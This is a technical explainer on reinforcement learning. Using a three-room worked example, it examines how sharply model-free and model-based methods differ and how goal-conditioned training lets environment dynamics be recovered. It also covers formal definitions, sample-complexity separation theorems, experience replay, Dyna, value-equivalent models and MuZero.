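# Model-free and model-based reinforcement learning: how sharp the distinction is, and how training on many goals blurs it

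## Reinforcement learning with and without a model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its own actions, without being shown correct answers. After each action, the agent's surroundings (the environment) change, and the agent receives a number that scores the outcome. Over many rounds, it shifts towards behaviour that brings higher scores. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at backgammon and Go.

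Textbooks divide reinforcement learning methods into two families. A model-based method works out what to do using a model of the environment, which it either learns or receives from its designers. A model-free method learns from experience which actions lead to reward, without such a model. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the trial-and-error learning of model-free methods as "almost the opposite of planning".

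Theorems published in 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on the opposition between model-free and model-based learning. They show that, under certain conditions, how an environment works can be reconstructed from an agent trained to reach many different goals in it, even if nobody built a model into the agent. Whether this makes the agent "model-based" depends on what the term means, and defining it precisely takes a little mathematics.

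### States, actions, rewards and values

At each time step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which is a single number. The *transition function*, or the dynamics, gives the probability P(s'|s,a) that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The state must contain enough information that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next (the Markov property). Control engineers study the same setup but use different terms. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that their "controller" is the agent's decision rule and their "cost" is a reward with the sign flipped.

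That decision rule is the *policy*. It gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state or for each history of states and actions. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run, which researchers usually make precise by discounting later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor*, gamma, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If gamma is 0.5, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if the next action brings it, 0.5 if it comes one step later, and 0.25 if it comes two steps later.

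The *value function* gives the expected discounted future reward from each state under some policy. The *Q-function* gives the same quantity for a state and a first action. A state can have a high value without giving any reward itself, as when a corridor leads to a room with a large reward. The most useful Q-function is the optimal one, which assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after its first action. An agent that has it can choose the available action with the highest Q-value. This makes model-free control possible because, as Sutton and Barto point out, the agent can choose without knowing the environment's dynamics, since the Q-function already stores the result of looking one step ahead.

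### Three rooms

The three-room example is about the smallest environment in which model-free and model-based methods visibly differ. Its rooms are a Hall, a Lab and a Store, and in each one the agent can choose "left" or "right".

- In the Hall, "left" leads to the Lab with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves the agent in the Hall. (Think of a door that usually sticks.)
- In the Hall, "right" always leads to the Store.
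- From the Lab and from the Store, either action returns the agent to the Hall.

Let the reward be 1 on each arrival in the Lab and 0 otherwise, with gamma at 0.5. The optimal values then satisfy the *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who popularised it in the 1950s:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\bigl[\,r(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

The value of an action is the reward for arriving in the next state plus the discounted value of the best action from there, averaged over the states the action might lead to.

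With three rooms, one can solve this by hand. If V is the value of the better action in the Hall, then the Lab and the Store are each worth 0.5V, because leaving them gives no reward and leads straight back to the Hall. Going right is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5V = 0.25V. Going left is worth 0.3 × (1 + 0.25V) + 0.7 × 0.5V = 0.3 + 0.425V. Going left is worth more, so V = 0.3 + 0.425V, which gives V = 0.3/0.575. So Q(Hall, left) is about 0.522 and Q(Hall, right) is about 0.130.

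That calculation used the 0.3. An agent that starts out ignorant of it has two ways to reach the same numbers.

### Learning the values directly

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is the classic model-free method. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action, six in this case. After each transition from s to s' by action a, with reward r, it changes one entry:

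$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The step size alpha sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and alpha is 0.1. The agent goes left in the Hall, arrives in the Lab and receives 1. The evidence is 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so Q(Hall, left) rises from 0 to 0.1. The agent can now discard the transition. Later it tries "left" in the Hall again, but the door sticks. The evidence is now 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the entry falls from 0.1 to 0.095.

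Over thousands of such updates, the successes pull the entry towards about 1.130 (the reward plus half the Lab's value) and the failures pull it towards about 0.261 (half the Hall's value). With three successes for every seven failures, the pulls balance at 0.522. This result depends on the probability 0.3, although the algorithm never stores that number. Sutton and Barto state that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink in a suitable way. In the three rooms, the agent must therefore still sometimes go right, even after "left" looks better.

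### Counting first, then planning

A model-based agent can use the very same transitions to estimate P. The simplest estimate is a fraction, and Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\hat P(s'|s,a)=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{x}n(s,a,x)}$$

where n(s,a,s') is the number of times that action a in state s led to s', and the sum runs over every state x that could have followed. If the agent has gone left ten times and reached the Lab four times, its estimate is 0.4. The Bellman equation then gives Q(Hall, left) as 0.667, which is too high because the agent has been lucky. As the count grows, the fraction settles near 0.3 and the value near 0.522.

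The second half of the method is *planning*, which means doing extra computation on the model, without new experience, to improve a choice, a value or a policy. One way to plan is to set all values to 0 and repeatedly update them using the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. With the correct model, Q(Hall, left) rises through 0.3, 0.405, 0.464 and 0.493 toward 0.522, while Q(Hall, right) stays at 0 for two rounds and then rises through 0.075 and 0.101 toward 0.130.

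So the two methods agree in the limit, and the choice between them depends on practical matters such as how much experience, memory and computation each needs. According to Sutton and Barto, methods that learn a model often make fuller use of limited experience and so need fewer interactions with the environment, while direct methods are simpler and aren't affected by the biases of a badly designed model. For n states and a fixed policy, storing the estimated model may take memory of order n², and solving for the values exactly may take about n³ computational steps. Methods like Q-learning approximate that solution with memory of order n.

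The two agents also differ in what they can reuse when the task changes. If the reward moves from the Lab to the Store, the model-based agent's counts are as accurate as before, and it only has to plan again. The Q-table's values, however, were learned for a reward at the Lab and no longer apply.

### From one goal to many

An outsider could learn almost nothing about the environment from the finished agent's policy. If we replace the 0.3 with an unknown success probability p, the Bellman equation gives a value of 4p/(2 + p) for going left and p/(2 + p) for going right. The first value is four times the second for any p above 0, so "left" is the best action in the Hall whether the success probability is 1 in 100 or 1. An observer who sees the agent go left could infer only that the door probably opens sometimes.

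The values are more informative, since 4p/(2 + p) does change with p, but with only one goal they still leave much about the environment undetermined. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deterministic maze with a reward only at the exit. The optimal value of a cell is gamma to the power of its distance from the exit. The values therefore show whether an action brings the agent closer to the exit, but not which cell it leads to when several are at the same distance.

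But agents increasingly train on more than one goal. A *goal-conditioned agent* has a policy or a value function that takes the goal as an additional input, so the agent can act differently in the same state when given a different goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes the goal in its definition of a policy, which maps a history and a task to action probabilities. In robotics, goal conditioning makes a trained controller steerable, though *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that performance is generally most dependable for goals that the training covered well.

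In the three-room example, the goal can be any of the rooms, with a reward of 1 for each step that ends there. The optimal values in the Hall are then:

| Goal | Q(Hall, left) | Q(Hall, right) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0.522 | 0.130 | left |
| Store | 0.567 | 1.333 | right |
| Hall | 1.478 | 0.870 | left |

(When the Hall is the goal, "left" wins because the door usually sticks, and a step that leaves the agent in the Hall counts as ending there.)

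An agent with this table has six numbers about the Hall, compared with two for the one-goal agent, and the transition probabilities affect all three rows. Its best actions reveal much less than these numbers do. They are the same for every success probability strictly between 0 and 1, so even a policy for all three rooms cannot show that the probability is 0.3. Inferring that number from choices alone requires goals that make the agent weigh the sticking door against something else.

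### What the algorithm computes, what the agent encodes, what it uses

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, trace the dispute over whether agents need models to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations of it. They ask whether flexible, goal-directed behaviour requires a world model or whether model-free learning is enough. They define a *world model* as an approximation of the transition function, with bounded error, that an agent could use to plan. A representation of the current state alone does not qualify, since an agent can represent that it is in the Hall without having any information about what "left" does there. Letcher and colleagues ask the closely related question of when model-free agents implicitly encode an accurate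 model of their environment.

It is easy to slide between three different claims here.

One question is what an algorithm computes, which can be answered by reading the code. In the three rooms, Q-learning stores six value estimates and no transition probabilities, while the counting method stores transition counts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that the designers of a model-based system decide where the model is and how the system learns it, so there is no doubt that the model is there. Some algorithms are still hard to classify, and the answer can depend on which definition of "model-based" one uses.

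What a trained agent encodes is a separate question from whether its algorithm uses a model. If Q-learning is run for each of the three goals, the algorithm is still model-free, but the finished table might completely determine the transition function. The agent would then have an *implicit model*, meaning a world model that someone can recover from the agent although no component was built to be one. Richens and colleagues make a similar claim about policies when they call learning a sufficiently capable goal-conditioned policy "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model.

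This doesn't show whether the agent uses that information. A person may be able to calculate the 0.3 from a table of Q-values, but an agent that uses the table to act never does that calculation. It looks up the row for its current room and goal and picks the action with the larger value. A large neural network trained on many goals might work the same way, or it might use something like a model before it acts. To find out which, researchers would have to study its internal workings and how it behaves when the reward or the environment changes.

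## Four ways of defining the distinction

Researchers can disagree about whether an algorithm is model-based even when they can read its code, because they use different definitions. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023), in *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods*, point out that the field has no agreed formal definitions. Researchers either propose their own or prove results about a few algorithms that everyone would classify the same way. At least four definitions are in use, based on an algorithm's procedure, what it predicts, how much memory it needs and what it can observe of the environment.

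### Procedure

The textbook definition, used so far, classifies an algorithm by its procedure, according to whether it uses a model to learn or to act. The classification therefore depends on what counts as a model. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond. This includes both a *distribution model*, which lists every possible next state with its probability, and a *sample model*, which produces only one possible next state each time it runs. A simulator in which the sticking door opens in about 3 runs out of 10 is a sample model, even if the number 0.3 appears nowhere in its code.

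Moerland and colleagues set two conditions for model-based reinforcement learning. First, the algorithm must have a model, learned or known, that gives it "reversible access" to the dynamics, meaning that it can return to the same state and try a different action, as people do when they think through a chess move. Second, it must learn a value function or a policy for the whole state space. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, meets both conditions because the rules of Go serve as its model and it learns values and a policy for all positions. The counting agent in the three rooms would fail the second condition if it used its learned model to look a few steps ahead before each action and then discarded the results. Moerland and colleagues call this "planning over a learned model" and acknowledge that some researchers would consider it model-based.

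The distinction is harder to draw when the designers don't write the planning steps themselves. In what Moerland and colleagues call *implicit model-based reinforcement learning*, the designers put model learning, planning or both inside one large computation, and train all of it to produce good values or actions. In a Value Iteration Network, for example, the designers fix the planning procedure (repeated Bellman updates inside a neural network), and training shapes the model that these updates use. In the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, even the planning is left to training. This recurrent neural network runs through several cycles of computation before it gives an answer. It has no component for a model or for planning, and it trains on a standard model-free objective. Its designers called the approach "model-free planning" and found that the trained network performed better when it had more time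 to compute.

This network is model-free if judged by its code, but Moerland and colleagues list it among the implicit model-based methods. They also observe that an entire model-based procedure can look model-free from the outside, because all that matters is the action or value it produces. The procedural definition works well when designers have built a separate part for the model, but much less well when they haven't.

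### Content

Another common definition, described in *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction* (Janner, 2021), calls an algorithm model-based if it predicts future states at any point in its decision-making, and model-free otherwise. This classifies the two agents in the three rooms the same way as the procedural definition. The counting agent is model-based because it predicts that "left" leads to the Lab with probability 0.3, while the Q-learning agent is model-free because it predicts only that "left" is worth 0.522.

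Janner doubts that this is the important difference, and calls it "almost a detail". He argues that it matters more whether a method accounts for the long run during training or at the time of decision. A one-step model predicts only what happens next, so the agent has to chain many predictions together when it makes a decision. A value function already accounts for the long run because of its training. Errors accumulate in both cases. With a model, they grow along the chain of predictions, and with a value function, they spread from one estimate to another through the Bellman updates. Janner suggests that these may be two views of the same problem.

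His own *gamma-model* is a hybrid. It predicts the state at a random future time instead of at the next step, and the discount factor, gamma, determines how much less likely later times are. It assumes the agent follows a fixed policy, and it learns by the same kind of update as Q-learning, in which the current estimate helps set the next target. When gamma is 0, it is an ordinary one-step model.

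In the three rooms, with gamma at 0.5 and an agent that always goes left, a gamma-model would give the Lab a probability of about 0.261 from the Hall. This is exactly half of Q(Hall, left), which is about 0.522, and the factor of a half only turns a discounted sum into a probability. The two numbers therefore carry the same information, but if we classify algorithms by content, one that learns 0.261 as the probability of a state is model-based and one that learns 0.522 as an expected reward is model-free.

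### Memory

Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, needed a definition that they could use in a proof. Their intuition was that model-based algorithms generally keep some information about transitions while model-free ones keep only values, but they found it difficult to turn this into a hard and fast rule. They settled for a definition that they described as "crisp, if somewhat unintuitive". For S states and A actions, an algorithm is model-free if its memory use is always

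$$o(S^2A)$$

The small o means that the memory, as a fraction of S²A, shrinks toward zero as the environment grows. S²A is the size of a full transition table, which has one probability for each combination of state, action and next state. A Q-table has only SA entries. In the three-room example, the transition table has 18 entries and the Q-table has 6, but the definition is about growth. With 1,000 rooms, they would have 2 million and 2,000.

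An agent that assumes its environment is deterministic can store, for each state and action, only the state that followed last time, and plan with this list, as the simplest version of the Dyna algorithm does. With 1,000 rooms the list has 2,000 entries, no more than the Q-table. By the memory definition this agent is model-free, even though it has a model, uses it to predict states, and plans. Its model would be bad in the three-room example, because if the door stuck last time, the agent would predict that it always sticks. Conversely, a Q-learning agent that keeps a complete log of its experience for replay will eventually need more than S²A memory, so it counts as model-based by this definition even though it has never estimated a transition probability.

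The memory definition no longer separates the two kinds of agent once a neural network replaces the table. An image of just 100 black or white pixels can take about 10³⁰ forms, so no agent can keep a table with an entry for each. Its designers use a network instead, and they choose its size. They could train a network with a million weights either to output Q-values or to predict the next image. In both cases it stores a million numbers, far fewer than S²A, so both agents count as model-free under this definition. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) make this objection in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, where they write that the memory definition is specialised to tables.

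A model can also be much smaller than a Q-table. Sun and colleagues study *factored* environments, in which a state consists of several variables and each variable's next value depends on only a few of them. For example, an environment might have 20 variables with four possible values each, two actions and 22 time steps. If each variable's next value depends only on its current value, the action and the time step, 14,080 numbers describe the dynamics completely. A Q-table would need entries for about 1.1 trillion combinations of values at every time step.

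For tables, though, the definition helped settle whether learning to act well takes as much experience as learning how the environment works. Researchers wanted a guarantee that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent acts clearly worse than optimally grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the accuracy required. Until 2006, every algorithm known to have this guarantee built a model and solved it.

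Delayed Q-learning, which Strehl, Li and colleagues introduced, was the first that didn't. It starts every Q-value at the highest possible value and always takes the action with the highest estimate. It lowers an estimate only after averaging a fixed number of experiences, and only if the average shows the estimate was clearly too high. Rarely tried actions therefore keep high estimates, so the agent explores them.

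Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, compare it with R-MAX, a model-based algorithm. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the number of poor steps by

$$\text{R-MAX: }\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}\qquad\text{Delayed Q-learning: }\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}$$

where epsilon is the shortfall in value above which a step counts as poor. R-MAX has to get S²A transition probabilities right, and Delayed Q-learning only SA values. But Delayed Q-learning's bound gets worse faster when one asks for more accuracy or looks further ahead. If epsilon is 0.1 and gamma is 0.5, its bound is the lower one only in environments with more than 40 states, and if gamma is 0.9, only with more than 1,000.

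These are worst-case bounds, and the algorithms may do much better in practice. Strehl and colleagues also note that R-MAX's extra factor of S can disappear when each action has only a few possible outcomes, as in the three rooms. Sun and colleagues cite later work on tabular problems that found almost no gap in sample efficiency between model-based and model-free methods. So where the memory definition does apply, neither kind of method is clearly more sample-efficient.

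### Access

Sun and colleagues define model-free algorithms by what they can see. Let G be a class of functions that take a state x and an action a and return a number, such as a set of candidate Q-functions. The *G-profile* of a state is the list of all the values that these functions give it:

$$\Phi_{\mathcal G}(x)=\bigl[\,g(x,a)\,\bigr]_{g\in\mathcal G,\;a\in\mathcal A}$$

An algorithm is model-free using G if it never has access to x itself, only to this list.

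For example, suppose that G contains only the optimal Q-function for a reward at the Lab. In the Hall, the agent sees the values 0.522 and 0.130. In both the Lab and the Store, it sees 0.261 twice, because both rooms lead only back to the Hall. It therefore can't tell the Lab from the Store using these values alone.

The definition covers policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, and Q-learning with a neural network. Both handle an observation only by evaluating functions from some class on it or, during training, by checking how the result changes when the parameters change slightly. The definition excludes some algorithms that Sun and colleagues themselves regard as model-free, such as those that estimate how often the agent will be in each state and take each action.

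With a table, the restriction has no effect. The usual class for a table contains every possible function of states and actions, including one that is 1 in the Lab and 0 everywhere else, so the counting agent could work out its room from the profile. It could then count transitions and plan, and still satisfy the definition of model-free. Sun and colleagues accept this and call their definition uninteresting for tables, but it is useful in exactly the cases where the memory definition isn't.

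The table below applies the four definitions to four simple agents, counting whatever is not model-free as model-based.

| Agent | Procedure | Content | Memory | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | model-free | model-free | model-free | model-free |
| Transition counts, then planning | model-based | model-based | model-based | model-free |
| One stored outcome per state and action, then planning | model-based | model-based | model-free | model-free |
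| Neural network that predicts the next image, then planning | model-based | model-based | model-free | model-based |

### An exponential gap

A formal definition makes it possible to prove limits on every algorithm of a given kind, which comparisons of individual algorithms can't do. Tu and Recht proved that a model-based method needs fewer samples than one particular model-free method in a classic control problem with linear dynamics, but a better model-free method might still exist. Sun and colleagues proved a gap that no algorithm can close if it is model-free by their definition.

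Their environments work like combination locks. The agent makes d choices, each −1 or +1, and the state records them. Each environment has its own secret sequence. In the last step, every recorded choice that doesn't match the secret sequence becomes a 2, and the others stay the same. The reward is 1 if the final record contains no 2, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose d is 4, the secret is (+1, −1, −1, +1) and the agent tries (+1, +1, +1, +1). The final state is then (+1, 2, 2, +1). An agent that can read this state and knows how the locks work will change the second and third choices and succeed on its next attempt. Sun and colleagues' model-based algorithm handles a much wider range of factored environments, and the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

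The model-free agent observes the final state only through Q-functions. Sun and colleagues give it the optimal Q-functions for all 2^d possible secrets, so the correct one is among them. But all these environments have the same reward rule, so every function assigns the value 0 to a final state that contains a 2, wherever the 2 is. After a wrong attempt, the agent therefore observes only zeros in the final state. The profiles of the earlier states show only which choices the agent has made so far, so they don't help either. The agent has to try one sequence after another, and with 20 choices there are 1,048,576 possible sequences.

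In the theorem, H = d + 2 is the number of time steps. If the number of attempts a model-free algorithm uses grows more slowly than 2^H, then in some environment in the family it has at least a one-in-three chance of ending up with a policy whose value is more than 0.5 below the optimum of 1.

Sun and colleagues say the comparison is slightly uneven. The model-based algorithm must start with a class of models that includes the true one, whereas the model-free algorithm only needs a class that includes the true Q-function. The first assumption is stronger because a model determines its optimal Q-function, but many models can share the same Q-function.

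The result also depends heavily on which functions the model-free agent gets. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues also give the agent the optimal Q-functions for three more reward functions at each position in the record. The first gives a reward unless the entry is −1, the second unless it is +1, and the third unless it is 2. At each position, exactly one of the three values is 0, which reveals the entry. The agent can then read the whole final state, and the number of attempts it needs no longer grows with d.

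It is still model-free by their definition, but having value functions for many goals instead of one was enough to remove an exponential barrier. Sun and colleagues argue that the smaller class is the natural one for a comparison because it is the smallest that is sure to contain the right Q-function and policy. That is reasonable for proving a lower bound, but it means the theorem applies only to agents with value functions for a single reward.

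### Planners on the same side as Q-learning

Sun and colleagues' efficient algorithm works only if the family of environments it might face is specified in advance. To address this weakness, Pinon and colleagues looked for a family that a general-purpose method can solve. They also widened the class of methods that fail.

An algorithm in their class can generate transitions from any state it has encountered, any number of times, so it can plan by searching through a tree of possible futures. But it gets information about the state that an action leads to only by evaluating functions on that state, and these functions must come from learning procedures that treat all coordinates of the state alike. Shuffling the coordinates in the same way in the training data and the new state must leave the output unchanged. This is a natural property for a learner that has no information about what each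 coordinate means. Pinon and colleagues prove that standard neural networks with random initial weights have this property on average.

The class includes Q-learning with neural networks, common policy-gradient methods and tree search. The lower bound applies to the number of times the algorithm generates a transition or evaluates a state. For a planner with a perfect simulator, it is therefore a bound on computation, not on real experience.

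Their family of problems also contains a lock, but with a second route to the reward. Whatever action the agent takes at the start, a coin flip sends it to one of two sides.

- On the easy side, the agent's actions have no effect. With probability 1/3 it ends in the rewarding state, and otherwise it gets nothing.
- On the lock side, the agent makes H − 2 binary choices. The final state then shows a pair of digits for each choice, (1, 0) if it matches the secret and (0, 1) if it doesn't. If all the choices match, the agent gets the reward and is in the same final state as a lucky agent on the easy side.

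An agent that acts at random will therefore reach the rewarding state in about one attempt in six, nearly always on the easy side. Reaching it on the lock side is difficult.

On the lock side, every failed final state has the same number of 1s, in coordinates that were 0 in every state the learner has trained on. The algorithms in the class treat coordinates alike, so they cannot tell these states apart and never find out which of their choices were right. Generating more transitions doesn't help a tree search, because every failed branch ends in one of these states. The number of calls needed again grows like 2^H.

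The successful method is simple and goal-conditioned. It collects random attempts and chooses a final state that brought a reward as its goal. From the same attempts, it learns to predict the agent's action at each step, given the state at that step and the final state. It then takes the action predicted for the current state and the goal.

Suppose the secret is 0, 1. Choosing 1, 1 ends in (0, 1), (1, 0), and choosing 0, 0 ends in (1, 0), (0, 1). Both attempts fail, but together they show that 0 at the first step and 1 at the second each lead to (1, 0). The goal has (1, 0) in both places, so the method chooses 0 and then 1, a sequence it has never tried. Pinon and colleagues prove that the number of attempts it needs is polynomial in H.

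They also ran neural-network versions on horizons of up to about 50 steps. The goal-conditioned method trained on 1,000 attempts. Fitted Q-iteration, a relative of Q-learning, and Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used policy-gradient method, trained on 50,000 each. Both soon failed as the horizon grew, while the goal-conditioned method kept succeeding for much longer. Simple counting would suggest about the same result, since at a horizon of 20 the lock has 262,144 possible sequences and only about 25,000 of the 50,000 attempts reach that side.

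In the experiment, Pinon and colleagues tuned the goal-conditioned method at a horizon of 45 and the other two at 12 and 17, so the methods weren't equally well tuned for the long-horizon comparison. They also didn't test a model-based method, so only the proof supports the claim about planners.

The theorem also does not cover all model-based methods. Pinon and colleagues list several exceptions, which do more with a model than generate transitions from it. Some differentiate through a smooth learned model to work out how a small change in an action would change the outcome. Others plan with a symbolic description of the dynamics. The theorem also does not cover value functions that take a goal as input. The proof does not rule out that these methods can solve the problems, but it does not show that they can.

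Both separations are exact, but they divide the algorithms in different places. Sun and colleagues' theorem puts a planner with the right class of models on the efficient side, while Pinon and colleagues' theorem puts a tree search with a perfect simulator on the inefficient side, together with Q-learning. So neither theorem shows that "model-based" and "model-free", in the everyday procedural sense, are sharply different kinds of algorithm. The successful methods all learn from where an attempt ended, whereas the failing ones learn, in effect, only whether it ended well.

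Whether learning from the end state makes the goal-conditioned method model-based again depends on the definition. The method never predicts a future state, so it is model-free if the distinction is defined by content. But Moerland and colleagues count three types of dynamics model: forward models, which predict the next state; backward models, which predict what came before; and *inverse models*, which predict the action that leads from one state to another. The goal-conditioned method learns something very close to an inverse model, except that the two states can be many steps apart.

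## Algorithms that fit neither label: replay, Dyna and value-only models

Under the procedural definition, an algorithm is model-based if it uses a model to learn or to act. Several of the best-known algorithms can't be clearly classified this way. Some store raw experience and reuse it much as a planner uses a model. Others plan with a model not trained to predict states, and still others learn to predict states but never plan.

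### Replaying experience and simulating it

Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, adds planning to Q-learning. Experience replay, which Lin described in 1992, adds a memory of past transitions, called a buffer. Replay is part of DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that learned to play Atari video games. Researchers usually call Dyna model-based and DQN model-free, but the two loops are nearly the same:

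| | Dyna | Experience replay |
|---|---|---|
| After each real transition | update the Q-values and the model | add the transition to the buffer |
| Then, P times over | pick a state and action tried before, and let the model generate a reward and next state | draw a stored state, action, reward and next state |
| With each result | make a Q-learning update | make a Q-learning update |

The lucky agent in the three rooms reached the Lab on four of its ten tries, so its counts give a probability of 0.4. Drawing one of the ten stored transitions at random also gives the Lab with probability 0.4. With enough updates, and some experience of the other rooms, replay settles on the same overestimate as planning with the counts, 0.667.

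The buffer therefore serves as a model for every move it contains, and *Organizing Experience* (2018) describes it as acting as a model of the world. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) write both methods as one generic algorithm for model-based reinforcement learning, though they admit that including DQN stretches the word "model". They also count replay as planning, since it improves the agent with extra computation and no new data. When they increased the number of updates per real step in a small maze, a replay agent and a Dyna agent both finished their first 25 episodes faster, by similar amounts.

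### What a buffer can't do

A replay buffer contains only transitions the agent has experienced. A tabular model built from counts has the same limit, since it has no data on actions the agent never tried. A neural network model can generalise, so it can predict what would follow from a state or action that is missing from the buffer. This matters most for planning from the current state. In a rich environment the agent is hardly ever in exactly the same state twice, so the buffer will rarely contain any transitions from the state it is in now.

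Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this kind of planning in a maze of four connected rooms. Before each action, the agent searched its learned model to a fixed depth and used Q-values beyond that. Deeper search led to faster learning. The model doesn't have to be very accurate, because the agent uses its predictions only to choose actions. If the model wrongly predicts a shortcut, the agent tries the shortcut, and the real outcome corrects the model.

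A model can also run backwards. The agent takes a real state, predicts which state and action might have come before it, and updates the value of that earlier state. Errors in the model do little harm here because the update goes to a state that may not exist, whereas errors in a forward model corrupt the value of a real state. In the same maze, backward planning learned faster than forward planning. Replay was about as good as backward planning early on and slightly better later.

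Forward planning can also make value estimates diverge, as a two-state example shows. Suppose the agent estimates values with a single weight w, so that state 1 is worth w and state 2 is worth 2w. There are no rewards, so the correct weight is 0, and the discount factor gamma is 0.99. An update for a move from state 1 to state 2 pulls w towards 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, so the weight grows. An update at state 2 shrinks it. Replay keeps the two effects in balance, because a buffer of complete episodes contains a departure from state 2 for every arrival. Now suppose the agent plans forward from starting states drawn from a buffer that holds mostly state 1, and the model predicts mostly state 2 as the next state. There are then too few updates at state 2 to offset the growth, and the weight increases without limit.

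Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that uniform replay of complete episodes is stable for linear value estimates like these, but that replaying states and using a model to predict the next state can diverge.

### Rainbow against SimPLe

They therefore hypothesized that if an algorithm uses its model only to generate transitions from states it has already observed, and feeds those transitions to an otherwise model-free update, replay should do at least as well. A perfect model used this way would only reproduce the buffer, and an imperfect one should not improve on it.

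*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) had provided evidence against this. It introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict the game's screen and trains its policy only on simulated play. SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow, a strengthened DQN, on nearly all the games tested. But Rainbow's designers had tuned it for 50 million interactions, and SimPLe used about 100,000, or two hours of play. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted Rainbow to the smaller budget. Their version used a smaller network, updated after every step instead of every fourth, and started replaying after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. It also counted 20 steps of real reward, instead of 3, before relying on its own value estimate.

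The table compares the two on 26 games. A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches a human tester. The medians and means are calculated from the per-game scores that van Hasselt and colleagues list.

| | SimPLe | Adapted Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Real interactions per game | 102,400 | 100,000 |
| Transitions used for training | 15.2 million, simulated | 3.2 million, replayed |
| Median score | 10% | 16% |
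| Mean score | 36% | 29% |
| Games with the higher score | 10 | 16 |

Rainbow passed SimPLe's median after about 70,000 interactions. SimPLe has the higher mean, mainly because it did very well in a few games, such as Krull, where it reached 276% against Rainbow's 117%. So the experiment refutes the claim that simulated experience is far more data-efficient than replay, but it does not show that replay is generally better. It is also a weak test of the hypothesis itself, because the two systems differ in more than the source of their transitions.

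### Models that predict only what planning needs

Dyna and SimPLe at least train their models to predict what comes next. But an agent that plans only to find values has no use for much of that information. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

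$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\,[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,]$$

where the policy picks the action a, and the model supplies the expected reward r(s,a) and the next state s'. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about where actions lead. In the three rooms, with a reward for reaching the Lab, the Lab and the Store are both worth 0.261. A model could predict the right rewards (0.3 on average for going left, 0 for going right) but swap the two rooms, so that "right" leads to the Lab and "left" leads to the Store with probability 0.3. Going right is then worth 0 + 0.5 × 0.261 = 0.130, as in the true environment, and going left is still worth 0.522. An agent that starts with all values at 0 and plans with this model would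 compute the correct values in every round, because the two rooms have equal values throughout. The model is useful for planning even though it is wrong about every move out of the Hall, but it isn't a world model in the sense of an approximation of the transition function.

Adding the function that is 1 in the Lab and 0 elsewhere rules out the false model. For this function, the true update for going right is 0, but the false model gives 0.5. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models can shrink but not grow as policies and functions are added. In the three rooms, the policies "always left" and "always right" and three linearly independent functions are enough to rule out all but the true dynamics.

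The principle is most attractive when the model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues trained limited-capacity models on the four-room maze, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task. Models trained for value equivalence produced better policies than models trained to predict transitions, and the gap was widest for the smallest models.

### MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built the best-known agent of this kind, MuZero. It has three learned functions:

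- The *representation function* turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state, and returns a value and a probability for each action. These probabilities are called the *policy prior*.

MuZero chooses an action by searching a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and goes down the tree, favoring actions with a high estimated value, a high prior probability and few earlier visits. At the edge of the tree, the dynamics function computes a new hidden state and the prediction function estimates its value, which is then used to update the estimates along the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks an action according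 to how often the search visited each one.

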